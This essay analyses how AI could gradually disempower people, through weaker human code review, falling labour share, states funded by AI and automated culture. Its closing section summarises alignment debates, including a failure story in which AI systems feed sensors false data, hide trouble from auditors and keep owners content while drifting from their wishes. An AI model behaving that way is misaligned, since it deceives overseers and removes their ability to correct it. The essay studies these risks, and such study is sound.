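Nobody has measured such a gap across the economy, and in McKinsey's survey the share of firms reporting any effect on profit has not risen. Firms may still drop their checks early, because managers react to competition they expect. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained this in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel to find bad ones without crashing a plane, and organisations similarly imagine losing to a rival and change before it happens. Competition therefore changes firms much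 faster than the table suggests, and the forecasts they act on may be wrong.

### When human review becomes the bottleneck

As the work around a human check speeds up, the incentive to skip the check grows, even if the check takes no longer than before. Suppose a programmer takes eight hours to write a change and a colleague takes two hours to check it. Skipping the check would let them produce 25% more in the same total hours. If AI cuts the writing to one hour and the check still takes two, skipping it would triple their output.

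Software companies provide the best evidence so far that this happens. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

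The company got the doubling it wanted after ten months, as the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to check. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also looked less closely at what they did review. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

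This was also a fair test of Christiano's worry, since management had turned an easily measured number into a target. He and colleagues looked for signs that developers were gaming it and found little. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, the extra work leaned towards new features and bug fixes, and additional working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. So the number stayed fairly close to real work. But human review declined, because nobody had set a target for it and a merged pull request counted whether or not a person had read it.

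It is hard to say how much the company lost. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain later. The human reviews may not have been catching much, or they may have helped in ways the company didn't record. Reviews also teach colleagues how a program works, so doing fewer could leave the company with fewer capable reviewers in a few years, much as one would expect from anticipatory disinvestment.

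*Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar blind spot in trade. The savings from moving American manufacturing abroad were easy to count. The move also reduced autonomy, which the essay defines roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile, but that loss becomes visible only in a crisis. Similarly, a careful reviewer is valuable in the rare case where the program is badly wrong, and a monthly productivity figure will mostly miss that value.

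The company in the study was an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on its engineers' use of AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound. Data from elsewhere are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and this rate hardly changed. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, though it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written changes.

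*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs through faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their reviews took 91% longer. These figures are second-hand and from a vendor, but they fit the other results.

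Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that companies adopt AI review partly because the volume of changes is growing, and not simply because they like the tools. Between 39% and 46% of the developers surveyed used AI to write review comments that a person then checked, and between 13% and 23% let it write them autonomously. Almost everyone in the sample already had experience with AI review, so other developers probably use it less.

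All of this concerns software, where automated tests catch some mistakes and the law seldom requires a human reviewer. Within the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. Firms with old systems may therefore feel the pressure first from new competitors, and only later from their own productivity gains.

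### Where people can keep the decision

Regulation can keep people in a role by removing the advantage of dropping them. Large airliners still carry two pilots although automation does much of the flying, and no airline loses business over the cost because its competitors must pay it too. In the selection example, a common rule sets the growth gap to zero among the firms it covers. Such rules work best for services that people buy locally, like emergency hospital care. But chip designers compete worldwide, and version 1c of the Production Web depends on that kind of exposure to competition.

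Liability can erase or even reverse the growth advantage of firms that rely on unchecked decisions. If those decisions bankrupted about 5% of these firms each year, the group's 5-point advantage would disappear. But liability only protects against harm that someone can prove and attribute to a firm. It would do little against the manipulation Christiano describes, or against companies like those in the Production Web, which nobody can sue because everyone seems to be better off.

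Customers sometimes prefer a person to a machine. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and people still pay to watch humans play. This preference protects jobs that customers can see, possibly many of them, but it does much less to keep humans in charge of decisions that customers don't see. A patient can insist on a human doctor and never learn that software sets the hospital's budget and the length of his appointment.

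Some groups stay largely outside the market. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* gives churches, universities, homeowners and the Amish as examples, and argues that they shape society disproportionately because they can try ways of living that a company under financial pressure could not. A homeowner who has paid for a house, for example, needs little income to keep it. The essay argues more broadly that economic reasoning misses commitments that people honour at a loss, such as Britain's defence of the Falkland Islands, and it names Christiano among those who rely heavily on economic abstractions. This criticism also applies to the selection example, which leaves out voters, courts and armies. But a group can preserve its own way of life without influencing the rest of the economy, which gradual disempowerment also concerns.

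States have kept uncompetitive human roles for long periods when no rival could take advantage. Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa rulers. As he tells it, the government gathered gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country forgot the technology. The samurai, Japan's warrior class, stayed at the top of society for more than 200 years. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and cannon to force Japan to trade, and about fifteen years of upheaval followed. The new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, added that Japan probably had this freedom only because it was an island and hard to invade.

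Dafoe argues that military and economic competition forces people to adopt technology, in reply to an older school of historians who held that technology creates options but forces nobody to take them. People have real choices about a single machine, firm or city, and historians who study events at that scale find plenty of them. But a way of life that needs resources to sustain itself and spread eventually runs into others that are better at getting them. People can choose a less efficient path only until a rival is strong enough to end it.

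How long that takes again depends on the growth gap. A rival that starts out equal needs 46 years to become ten times as large if it grows 5 percentage points a year faster, and less than five years if it grows 50 points faster. Countries today also have more room than Tokugawa Japan did in one respect, because, as Dafoe acknowledges, military competition has declined a great deal. He adds that the fear of falling behind an adversary can still push a country to reform itself, well before any foreign force arrives.

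## How economies, states and cultures stop depending on people

A firm that lets software make its decisions may still need people for other work, and a government that does the same may still need taxpayers and soldiers. Much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on the implicit alignment with human interests that this need creates.

Their example is a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can afford it because someone pays her to work. Nobody in the chain has to care about her. If her employer no longer needed her and the café no longer needed baristas, the economy could keep running without supplying her with anything.

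The same dependence has limited even the worst governments. Regimes have seized property and murdered their own citizens, but they still needed people to grow food and carry guns, and they tended to collapse when they could no longer meet their people's basic needs. Every society so far has had this limit, so it is easy to overlook.

### Wages, spending and two kinds of loss

Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at about 60% and consumer spending at about 70%. Consumer spending was about 68% of GDP in 2024. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in nonfarm businesses at about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The two labour figures use different definitions, so the gap between them does not show that labour's share fell. But the Bureau's own series has dropped by several percentage points since 2000, mostly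 before generative AI.

Consumer spending is a poor warning sign, because shareholders and pensioners are consumers too. It could stay near 70% of GDP while wage earners accounted for less and less of it. Labour's share of GDP is more informative, since most people have no other large source of income. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as arithmetic, and people moved to work that required judgement about when to use them. If AI took over that work too, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to produce what workers want.

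The loss could be relative or absolute. Suppose a family's income doubles over 20 years while the economy grows twentyfold. The family lives better but is disempowered in relative terms, because its share of total spending has fallen by 90% and firms have far less reason to consider what it wants. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI companies also bid up the price of land and energy until rent and heating cost five times as much. The family's doubled income then no longer covers its basic needs, even if entertainment is almost free.

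Something like relative loss has happened before. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) cite "Engel's Pause" in Britain, from about 1790 to 1830, when output per worker rose quickly and real wages stagnated. Wages later recovered, but factories still needed workers then, and workers could bargain for a share of the gains. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would hold in an economy run by AI.

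### A model in which wages rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine would need to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so neglecting any of them holds back total output.

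Automation has two opposite effects on wages in this model. Machines take over some tasks and raise output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. But the same number of workers then crowd into fewer tasks, which makes each worker's labor less valuable. The first effect is stronger early on, so wages rise, but the second later becomes stronger and wages fall.

A small example shows the turn. Take one unit of labour and four units of capital, and make tasks fairly hard to substitute for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). If F is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, then until F reaches 80%,

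output = 1 / (F²/4 + (1 − F)²)

wage = (output × (1 − F))²

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 55% of tasks and fall back to their starting level by the time machines can do 80%. Automating the last fifth of tasks doesn't change wages any further. By then, so little work is left for people alone that some of them have to do tasks machines can do equally well, and the cost of the machines sets everyone's pay.

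The turning point always equals capital divided by capital plus labour, so with nine units of capital instead of four, it would come at 90%. Investment therefore protects wages, and Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

They simulate the race in four scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep rising. If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. If machines reach that point in five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI rapidly automates a large block of tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages also collapse, but around the ninth year capital catches up and wages start to grow again.

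If there are always harder tasks left to automate, slower automation is safer for wages, which counts against the claim that slow takeoff favours gradual disempowerment. With the parameters that Korinek and Suh use, wages in this case collapse for good only if machines take over more than about 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. That figure is illustrative, because the simulated economy can itself grow by 18% a year. If the number of tasks is finite, even slow automation eventually becomes full automation, and wages collapse however much people save.

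Wages can also collapse in the "business as usual" scenario if production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. In that case, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after about 25.

In this model, wages collapse when a worker earns no more than an equivalent machine, which can still be more than nothing. The model also has a single representative household that owns all the capital, so the household gets richer as its wages fall. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital, and those with only their labour to sell would bear the loss.

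### A model in which workers gain but their share vanishes

The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a more optimistic result for wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can eventually do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Energy production and science might be bottlenecks, while live performance and hospitality might be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work.

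A person's wage then depends on how much computing power her work saves. Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI. If they did, moving a small group of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce what they used to, would raise total output, and an efficient economy would already have moved them.

Even so, labour's share of income falls towards zero, because computing power grows without limit and the number of people doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all existing computers together can perform about 10²¹. On these estimates, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of all those computers. Computing power has grown about a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace it would take another 30 to 40 years to match the brains' total. Restrepo's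 formula would then cap labour's share at 50%, and a further tenfold increase in computing power would lower the cap to 9%. Doing a person's job may take far less computing than a brain uses, so computers could reach this point much sooner.

The two models are closer than their main results make them appear. Restrepo compares future wages with those in an economy without computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages after the collapse also equal wages without any automation (first and last rows of the table). Today's workers earn more than that because they already work alongside machines, and they could lose this premium in either model. Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly if a shortage of computing power sets the pace of automation, but can drop suddenly during the transition if new algorithms set it.

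Restrepo's guarantee also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Workers in the zone without AI would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise. But that rise need not benefit people who own no land, and Kulveit and colleagues expect absolute disempowerment to come partly through this competition for resources.

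Other economists think that labour would keep more than a vanishing share of income. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical tasks cost more to automate than mental ones, and finds that labour can keep a positive share of income even with unlimited growth in computing. This would protect electricians better than lawyers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking AI's work will be the bottleneck, so people will have to specialise in setting goals, verifying results and accepting liability. But verification supports wages only if firms pay people to do it, and the software company that He and colleagues studied let human review decline as its output grew.

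For gradual disempowerment, labor's falling share of income matters more than the level of wages. In Restrepo's model, people could be richer than ever and still contribute almost none of what the economy produces.

### What states need from their citizens

Governments need citizens mainly for money, force and administration. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need drove rulers to build more responsive institutions. Rulers had to educate workers to make them productive and offer soldiers something in return to motivate them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within about two generations.

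The tax link weakens as labour's share of income falls. Irwin, Wu and Barez reproduce a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

s / (1 + e × s)

Here s is labour's share of income and e measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If e is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of GDP when labour earns 60% of income, and less than 10% when labour earns 10%. A government could make up the difference by taxing AI companies, but it would then have more reason to look after those companies than to educate its citizens.

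Soldiers and police also limit what a government can do, because they can refuse orders. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed within days. Rulers must also avoid angering the families and towns their soldiers come from. Autonomous weapons would not refuse orders for the reasons people do, and AI surveillance could detect a protest movement before it grew large enough to influence the government.

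Officials also exercise discretion when they decide how to apply a rule to a particular person. If AI took over this work, services might become faster and less corrupt. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones. Kulveit and colleagues count this as relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, the state treats its citizens as a nuisance or a threat and has nothing to lose by mistreating them.

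These three dependencies could fade at different times. The tax base could shift from workers to AI companies within a few years of a wage collapse, but armies change slowly, and a government might keep human officers long after it stopped needing human taxpayers. The public's remaining protection would then depend on whether those officers still identified with it.

### The comparison with oil states

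Some governments are already funded largely by money that their citizens don't earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them as a preview of a state funded by AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez make the same comparison, but they overstate it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to provide public jobs and subsidised services. Many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in government, which makes them a better example of relative disempowerment.

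The political scientist Michael Ross made the best-known statistical case that oil wealth impedes democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, including outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations, all of which could apply to AI. Oil governments can tax lightly and spend freely, which reduces people's demand for a say in politics. They can afford larger security forces. Oil wealth also does not move people into the industrial and service jobs that tend to accompany pressure for democracy.

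In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding. A country may have had weak institutions long before it found oil, and comparing it with other countries can make those institutions look like an effect of the oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over long periods to see whether each became more authoritarian as it relied more on natural resources. They found no such link, and many of their tests pointed towards a benefit.

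Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments captured profits that foreign companies had previously kept. A study that averages over a much longer period could miss the change.

If this reply is right, the effect of AI profits depends on who collects them. If a few companies kept the profits, AI would resemble oil before the 1970s, and the main danger would be a government that answered to those companies. If the state collected them, AI would resemble oil after that. Existing institutions probably matter too. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in the 1960s and has remained one, so a new source of revenue doesn't by itself undo an established democracy.

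Oil is also an imperfect model of AI, whose effect on accountability could be larger or smaller. Oil money pays soldiers and officials but can't replace them, so even the richest oil state has had to keep some of its people loyal. AI could replace many of them, which would make the state more independent of its people than oil did. But oil can make a government rich in a country with few other industries, while the countries that lead in AI mostly have large, diverse economies with many competing interests. The oil evidence supports the claim that a government's source of money can affect its accountability, but it is too disputed to show how much accountability a state funded by AI would lose.

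### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a kind of evolution in which beliefs, practices and works of art compete to spread. Until now, all of these have needed people to carry them. Recipes and crafts spread because they help the people who learn them. Harmful ideas can spread too, but a community that follows them too far tends to fail, and the ideas die out with it. The Shakers, an American religious sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have dwindled to a handful.

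An idea that AI systems can write, recommend and pass on depends less on healthy people to spread it. The usual small-scale example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Users later found that models from other companies would adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and it spread partly because people found it fascinating, so it illustrates how a pattern can persist in AI systems better than it illustrates a culture without people.

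Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, separates three human roles that AI could take over: making cultural works, choosing which ones people see, and being the friend, tutor or therapist with whom people form their opinions. Sahoo thinks the third would have the deepest effect, and that cultural loss is the hardest kind to resist because it is harder to notice. People notice when they can't find work, but if AI changes what they value, it also changes the standards by which they would judge the change.

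The argument makes sense but is hard to test, since people's contentment would count as evidence for it. It also treats culture as more uniform than it is. People compare their lives with those of their parents and of other communities, and many already complain about how social media has changed their habits. Sahoo provides no measurements but proposes an index that would track how much of culture people still make, select and take part in.

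Culture would also still need people as an audience after they stopped making most of it. A song written by AI needs someone to listen, and listeners can turn it off. Culture could become fully independent of people only if AI systems also became a large part of the audience. Even before then, AI may become very good at holding people's attention whether or not they benefit, which would make the ability to turn it off a weaker protection.

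### Why one system may not rescue another

If the economy stopped serving people, voters might expect the state to step in. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states, markets and cultures restrain each other, but point out that harm can spread through the same connections. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence lawmakers and public attitudes. The tobacco case can also support the opposite conclusion, because governments in many countries eventually banned most tobacco advertising, and smoking fell. But the industry still needed customers, and their health visibly suffered. Public health officials could count the deaths, while gradual disempowerment might not cause harm that can be counted this way.

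Redistribution can make up for lost wages but leave people dependent on the state. Suppose wages collapse, and the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can buy food again, and firms again have a reason to sell it to them. But the government no longer relies on citizens' taxes, and it could threaten to cut off their income. Citizens can still vote, but they can no longer put pressure on the government by threatening to strike or take their skills abroad. The economy now serves people only as long as the state does, and the state needs them less than it used to.

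Irwin, Wu and Barez propose taxing the use of AI, partly to prevent gradual disempowerment. The tax would replace lost revenue and could pay for public services. It would also fund the state from AI use instead of wages, a condition they compare to living on oil revenue.

Voting can evidently protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. Many pensioners no longer work and get most of their income from the state, yet politicians in rich democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions, because older people vote. But pensioners live among workers, who pay taxes, staff the police and expect to retire themselves. No democracy has yet tested whether votes would be enough if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position.

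As an alternative to state payments, Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. If citizens owned shares in it directly, a government would have to take their property to end that income, rather than just cut a budget, though citizens would still rely on courts to protect their ownership.

Korinek and Suh also consider reserving some jobs for people even when machines could do them. They call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Enough of them could keep wages growing even after full automation became possible, though the economy would produce less. Reserving the jobs of judges, soldiers and officials would also keep the state dependent on people who can refuse to cooperate. But a country under competitive pressure might automate these jobs to increase its output.

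Protecting culture and politics creates similar trade-offs. A state that regulated AI-made culture to protect its citizens would gain power over what they read and hear. Giving citizens more direct control over the state would make it more accountable, but also more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that no system can be relied on to repair the others, but their examples support the weaker claim that repairs carry risks. A country could combine several partial protections, and the outcome would depend on whether they all weakened at about the same time.

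### What the labour market shows so far

Payrolls are an obvious place to look for signs that AI is already ending the economy's dependence on people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no widespread job losses in records from ADP, a large American payroll company, on between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

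Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Firms have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay has not fallen noticeably. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, and employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist their own work. Irwin, Wu and Barez cite an earlier version of the study as evidence that unemployment in exposed junior jobs rose by 16%, but that figure described a relative fall in employment, which need not raise unemployment because young people who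 don't get one kind of job may find another.

Critics dispute that AI caused the decline in hiring in exposed occupations. Google economists blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reported. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. *What is really happening to jobs*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two studies that found such hiring was already declining during those eight months. Remote work may also have made inexperienced staff less attractive to employers, because they learn more slowly away from colleagues.

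Other data show little or no harm. According to SIEPR, unemployment among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, slightly less than the 0.85 points among the least exposed. A large Danish study found that AI changed which tasks workers did but not their employment, hours or earnings. In another study, firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10% over the next two years, although growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI.

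Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for remote work and exposure to interest rates. They also report evidence against a simple AI explanation. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive, not causal. AI probably explains some of the recent gap, since the tools became able to do much of this work between 2022 and 2025, but nobody yet knows how much.

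Even a proven effect on young workers would be weak evidence about political influence. A graduate who can't find a programming job has the same vote as before, and the state still taxes her parents' wages. Losing work might make people more politically active. Unemployed graduates can organise and protest, and governments may respond to a visible loss of jobs more quickly than to a slow loss of influence. People could also lose influence while employment stayed high, if AI took over the decisions of managers and officials.

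More direct evidence would include the share of government revenue that comes from wages and the number of soldiers and officials a state still needs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, neither of which appears in payroll records.

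## Whether AI that follows its users' wishes would prevent the loss

A slow takeoff gives developers more time to build AI systems that do what their users want. If gradual disempowerment happened only when AI failed to do that, the slow pace that gives AI time to spread would also make its spread safer. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such systems would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud said in an August 2025 interview with Wiblin that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what its user asked.

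An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its user or owner wants. It can still make mistakes, and its owner may want things that harm other people.

### Christiano's question about the aligned firm

In the comments under Critch's 2021 post about the Production Web, Christiano asked how its automated companies could harm people if their AI was aligned with the shareholders. Competition pushes every firm to automate, but an aligned firm can automate as fully and trade as quickly as any other. The only difference is that its profits go to its owners. If farmland or drinking water ran short, such a firm should work as hard to secure them as it does to build factories. Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive would not explain the situation to the board.

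Critch answered with a story about a board and its automated chief executive. The two meet regularly at first, so the board can correct decisions it dislikes. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down, but they can't agree to do it, partly because of competition law. The AI follows its instructions throughout, yet the company moves away from what its board members want.

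Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. Suppose each decision at a company preserves 99.99% of what its owners care about. The losses compound only if the errors all point the same way and nobody corrects them. If they do compound, 37% is left after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million. But an owner who could still redirect the company once a year would undo many of the errors.

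Christiano replied that the automated chief executive is misaligned. He wrote that a system that keeps him content while it drifts from what he wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. He would say the same of an AI that took his property and returned it only if he checked every day. He agreed that alignment does not make a system good at bargaining.

Another commenter questioned whether firms serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe, or by ruining another company they own shares in. An AI that perfectly maximised the share price would do the same. It could follow the board's instructions and still harm the board members, so the outcome depends largely on whether owners ask for a high share price or for what they hope to get from it.

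Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that governments would stop the process. He said that only a few states and companies matter, and that states already regulate firms for reasons much weaker than human extinction. With honest and very capable advisers, their leaders would know that unregulated competition could kill them too. He thought that reasonably good intent alignment would eliminate most of the risk, although the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous gambles. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century, and about a 3% chance that a single system would take over the world.

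Another commenter described a war that starts even though the AI on each side is loyal. Leaders hand military decisions to systems that are good at most things but bad at bargaining. The systems recommend, in good faith, threats that trigger automatically, and the threats lead to war too quickly for anyone to stop it. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely to systems that could not forecast the danger. Both positions depend on how well leaders can judge an AI's competence in a situation that has never arisen, and good results elsewhere could easily mislead them.

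Christiano and Critch moved closer to agreement. Both think that people need to solve alignment and cooperation, and they disagree mainly about where an additional researcher would do the most good. Critch expects each company to align AI only well enough to serve its own interests.

### Copying the winning strategy

Christiano's position relies on an argument from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, both players have the same kinds of moves and an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If she did, the first player could make any opening move and then follow her strategy, and both would be certain to win, which is impossible.

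Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies this idea to AI. Suppose unaligned AI systems, whose goals nobody wants, control 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AI control the other 99%. The unaligned systems might gain influence by building factories or investing in research, but people's own AI could do the same. People should therefore keep about 99% of the influence and can decide later what to do with it. Likewise, a firm that exists to pay for its owners' retirement in 30 years has the same reasons to grow in the meantime as a firm whose only goal is growth.

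People do have to consume something along the way, which slows the growth of their wealth. Christiano thinks the cost is small. Suppose everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate. After the economy has grown by a factor of G, an owner keeps this fraction of the original share:

G^(s/S − 1)

Here s is the owner's savings rate and S is the average. Christiano's example has an average savings rate of 99% and an economy that grows 10,000-fold. He estimated that an owner who saved 95% would lose about half of their original share, but this formula gives a loss of about 31%.

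| Owner's savings rate | Fraction of original share kept | Final wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900 times |
| 80% | 17% | 1,700 times |
| 50% | 1% | 100 times |

The owner who saves half of their income gets a hundred times richer but still loses almost all of their relative influence. Someone with a large fortune can easily save 95% of the income from it, but someone with modest savings may need to spend most of theirs. The argument therefore holds much better for the rich than for everyone else.

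It also assumes that aligned AI is as capable as unaligned AI. If owners have to give up some performance to make a system follow their wishes, their wealth grows more slowly, and less cautious firms again outgrow cautious ones. AI also has to be equally good at pursuing different goals. Christiano himself worries that it may be better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. If AI is better at raising a company's revenue than at improving its customers' lives, people who care about revenue will gain influence relative to people who care about the customers.

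Wei Dai, who debated the argument with Christiano, objected that owners make mistakes and that an AI that defers to them will lose to one that doesn't have to. Christiano answered that owners should ask the AI to make money and keep them in control of it, rather than give narrow orders such as starting a car company. This avoids many mistakes, but the AI then has to work out what its owner would want after careful thought, an idea Dai found unclear. Christiano also worries that people might not care about the distant future, or might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

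Critch suggested that companies interested only in production might cooperate better with one another than people do. Christiano asked for an example, since an American manufacturer that gave its secrets to Chinese rivals would fall behind, and one that sold them for a good price would also serve American interests. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less because they negotiate well. But two monopolies with aligned AI could make the same deal, so the example doesn't show that indifference to people is an advantage.

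Some strategies can't be copied. A small minority, for example, can't copy a majority's victory in a vote, however good its AI is. Copying also at best preserves the share that someone starts with, so it doesn't help people who own no capital. In the economy that Kulveit and colleagues fear, that group would include most people who now live on their wages.

### Machines that make things look good

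Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) shows that the answer depends heavily on what counts as aligned. In the story, AI runs factories, designs weapons and manages investments, and people can judge it only by the results. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. People fix the problem by penalising any system whose fraud they later discover. They also add auditors, cameras and satellites, and audit the auditors.

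These fixes work for years, and people become healthier and richer. But the world grows too complicated for them to follow, and eventually they can't tell whether a factory is making consumer goods or weapons without asking another AI, which was rewarded in training for making sure no trouble gets reported. In the end the machines disable the sensors or feed them false data, and the reports stay good even though people are dead or powerless.

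Christiano says that every machine in this story is misaligned, so it is not an example of loyal systems whose combined effect is bad. Each looks for outcomes that people will later rate highly instead of trying to give people what they want. The financial adviser can predict that its client will be furious about the Ponzi scheme. Other systems frighten or reassure people according to their training, whereas an aligned system would explain the danger as honestly as it could.

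The machines resemble Critch's automated chief executive, which also keeps people satisfied while it moves away from what they want. Critch calls that system imperfectly aligned, while Christiano calls it misaligned. Sammy Martin, who wrote about both scenarios in 2021, thinks this difference is mostly about wording. He sees the practical disagreement as whether constant vigilance can keep slightly misaligned systems safe. Critch puts more hope in better oversight, stronger institutions and weaker competition. Christiano would rather fix the systems themselves. In his story, vigilance works for a while and then fails.

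Martin is right that the two stories describe similar machines, but the definition of "aligned" matters to the claim that aligned AI would prevent the loss. If an aligned system is one that passes its owner's checks, both stories can happen with aligned AI. If it also has to care about what the owner would think of the result, Christiano's story can't happen, and Critch's becomes much harder to explain. A reply to a later critic of Kulveit and colleagues likewise argues that AI doing what its developer wants and approves of is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, but that AI carrying out what humanity would want on reflection would be enough.

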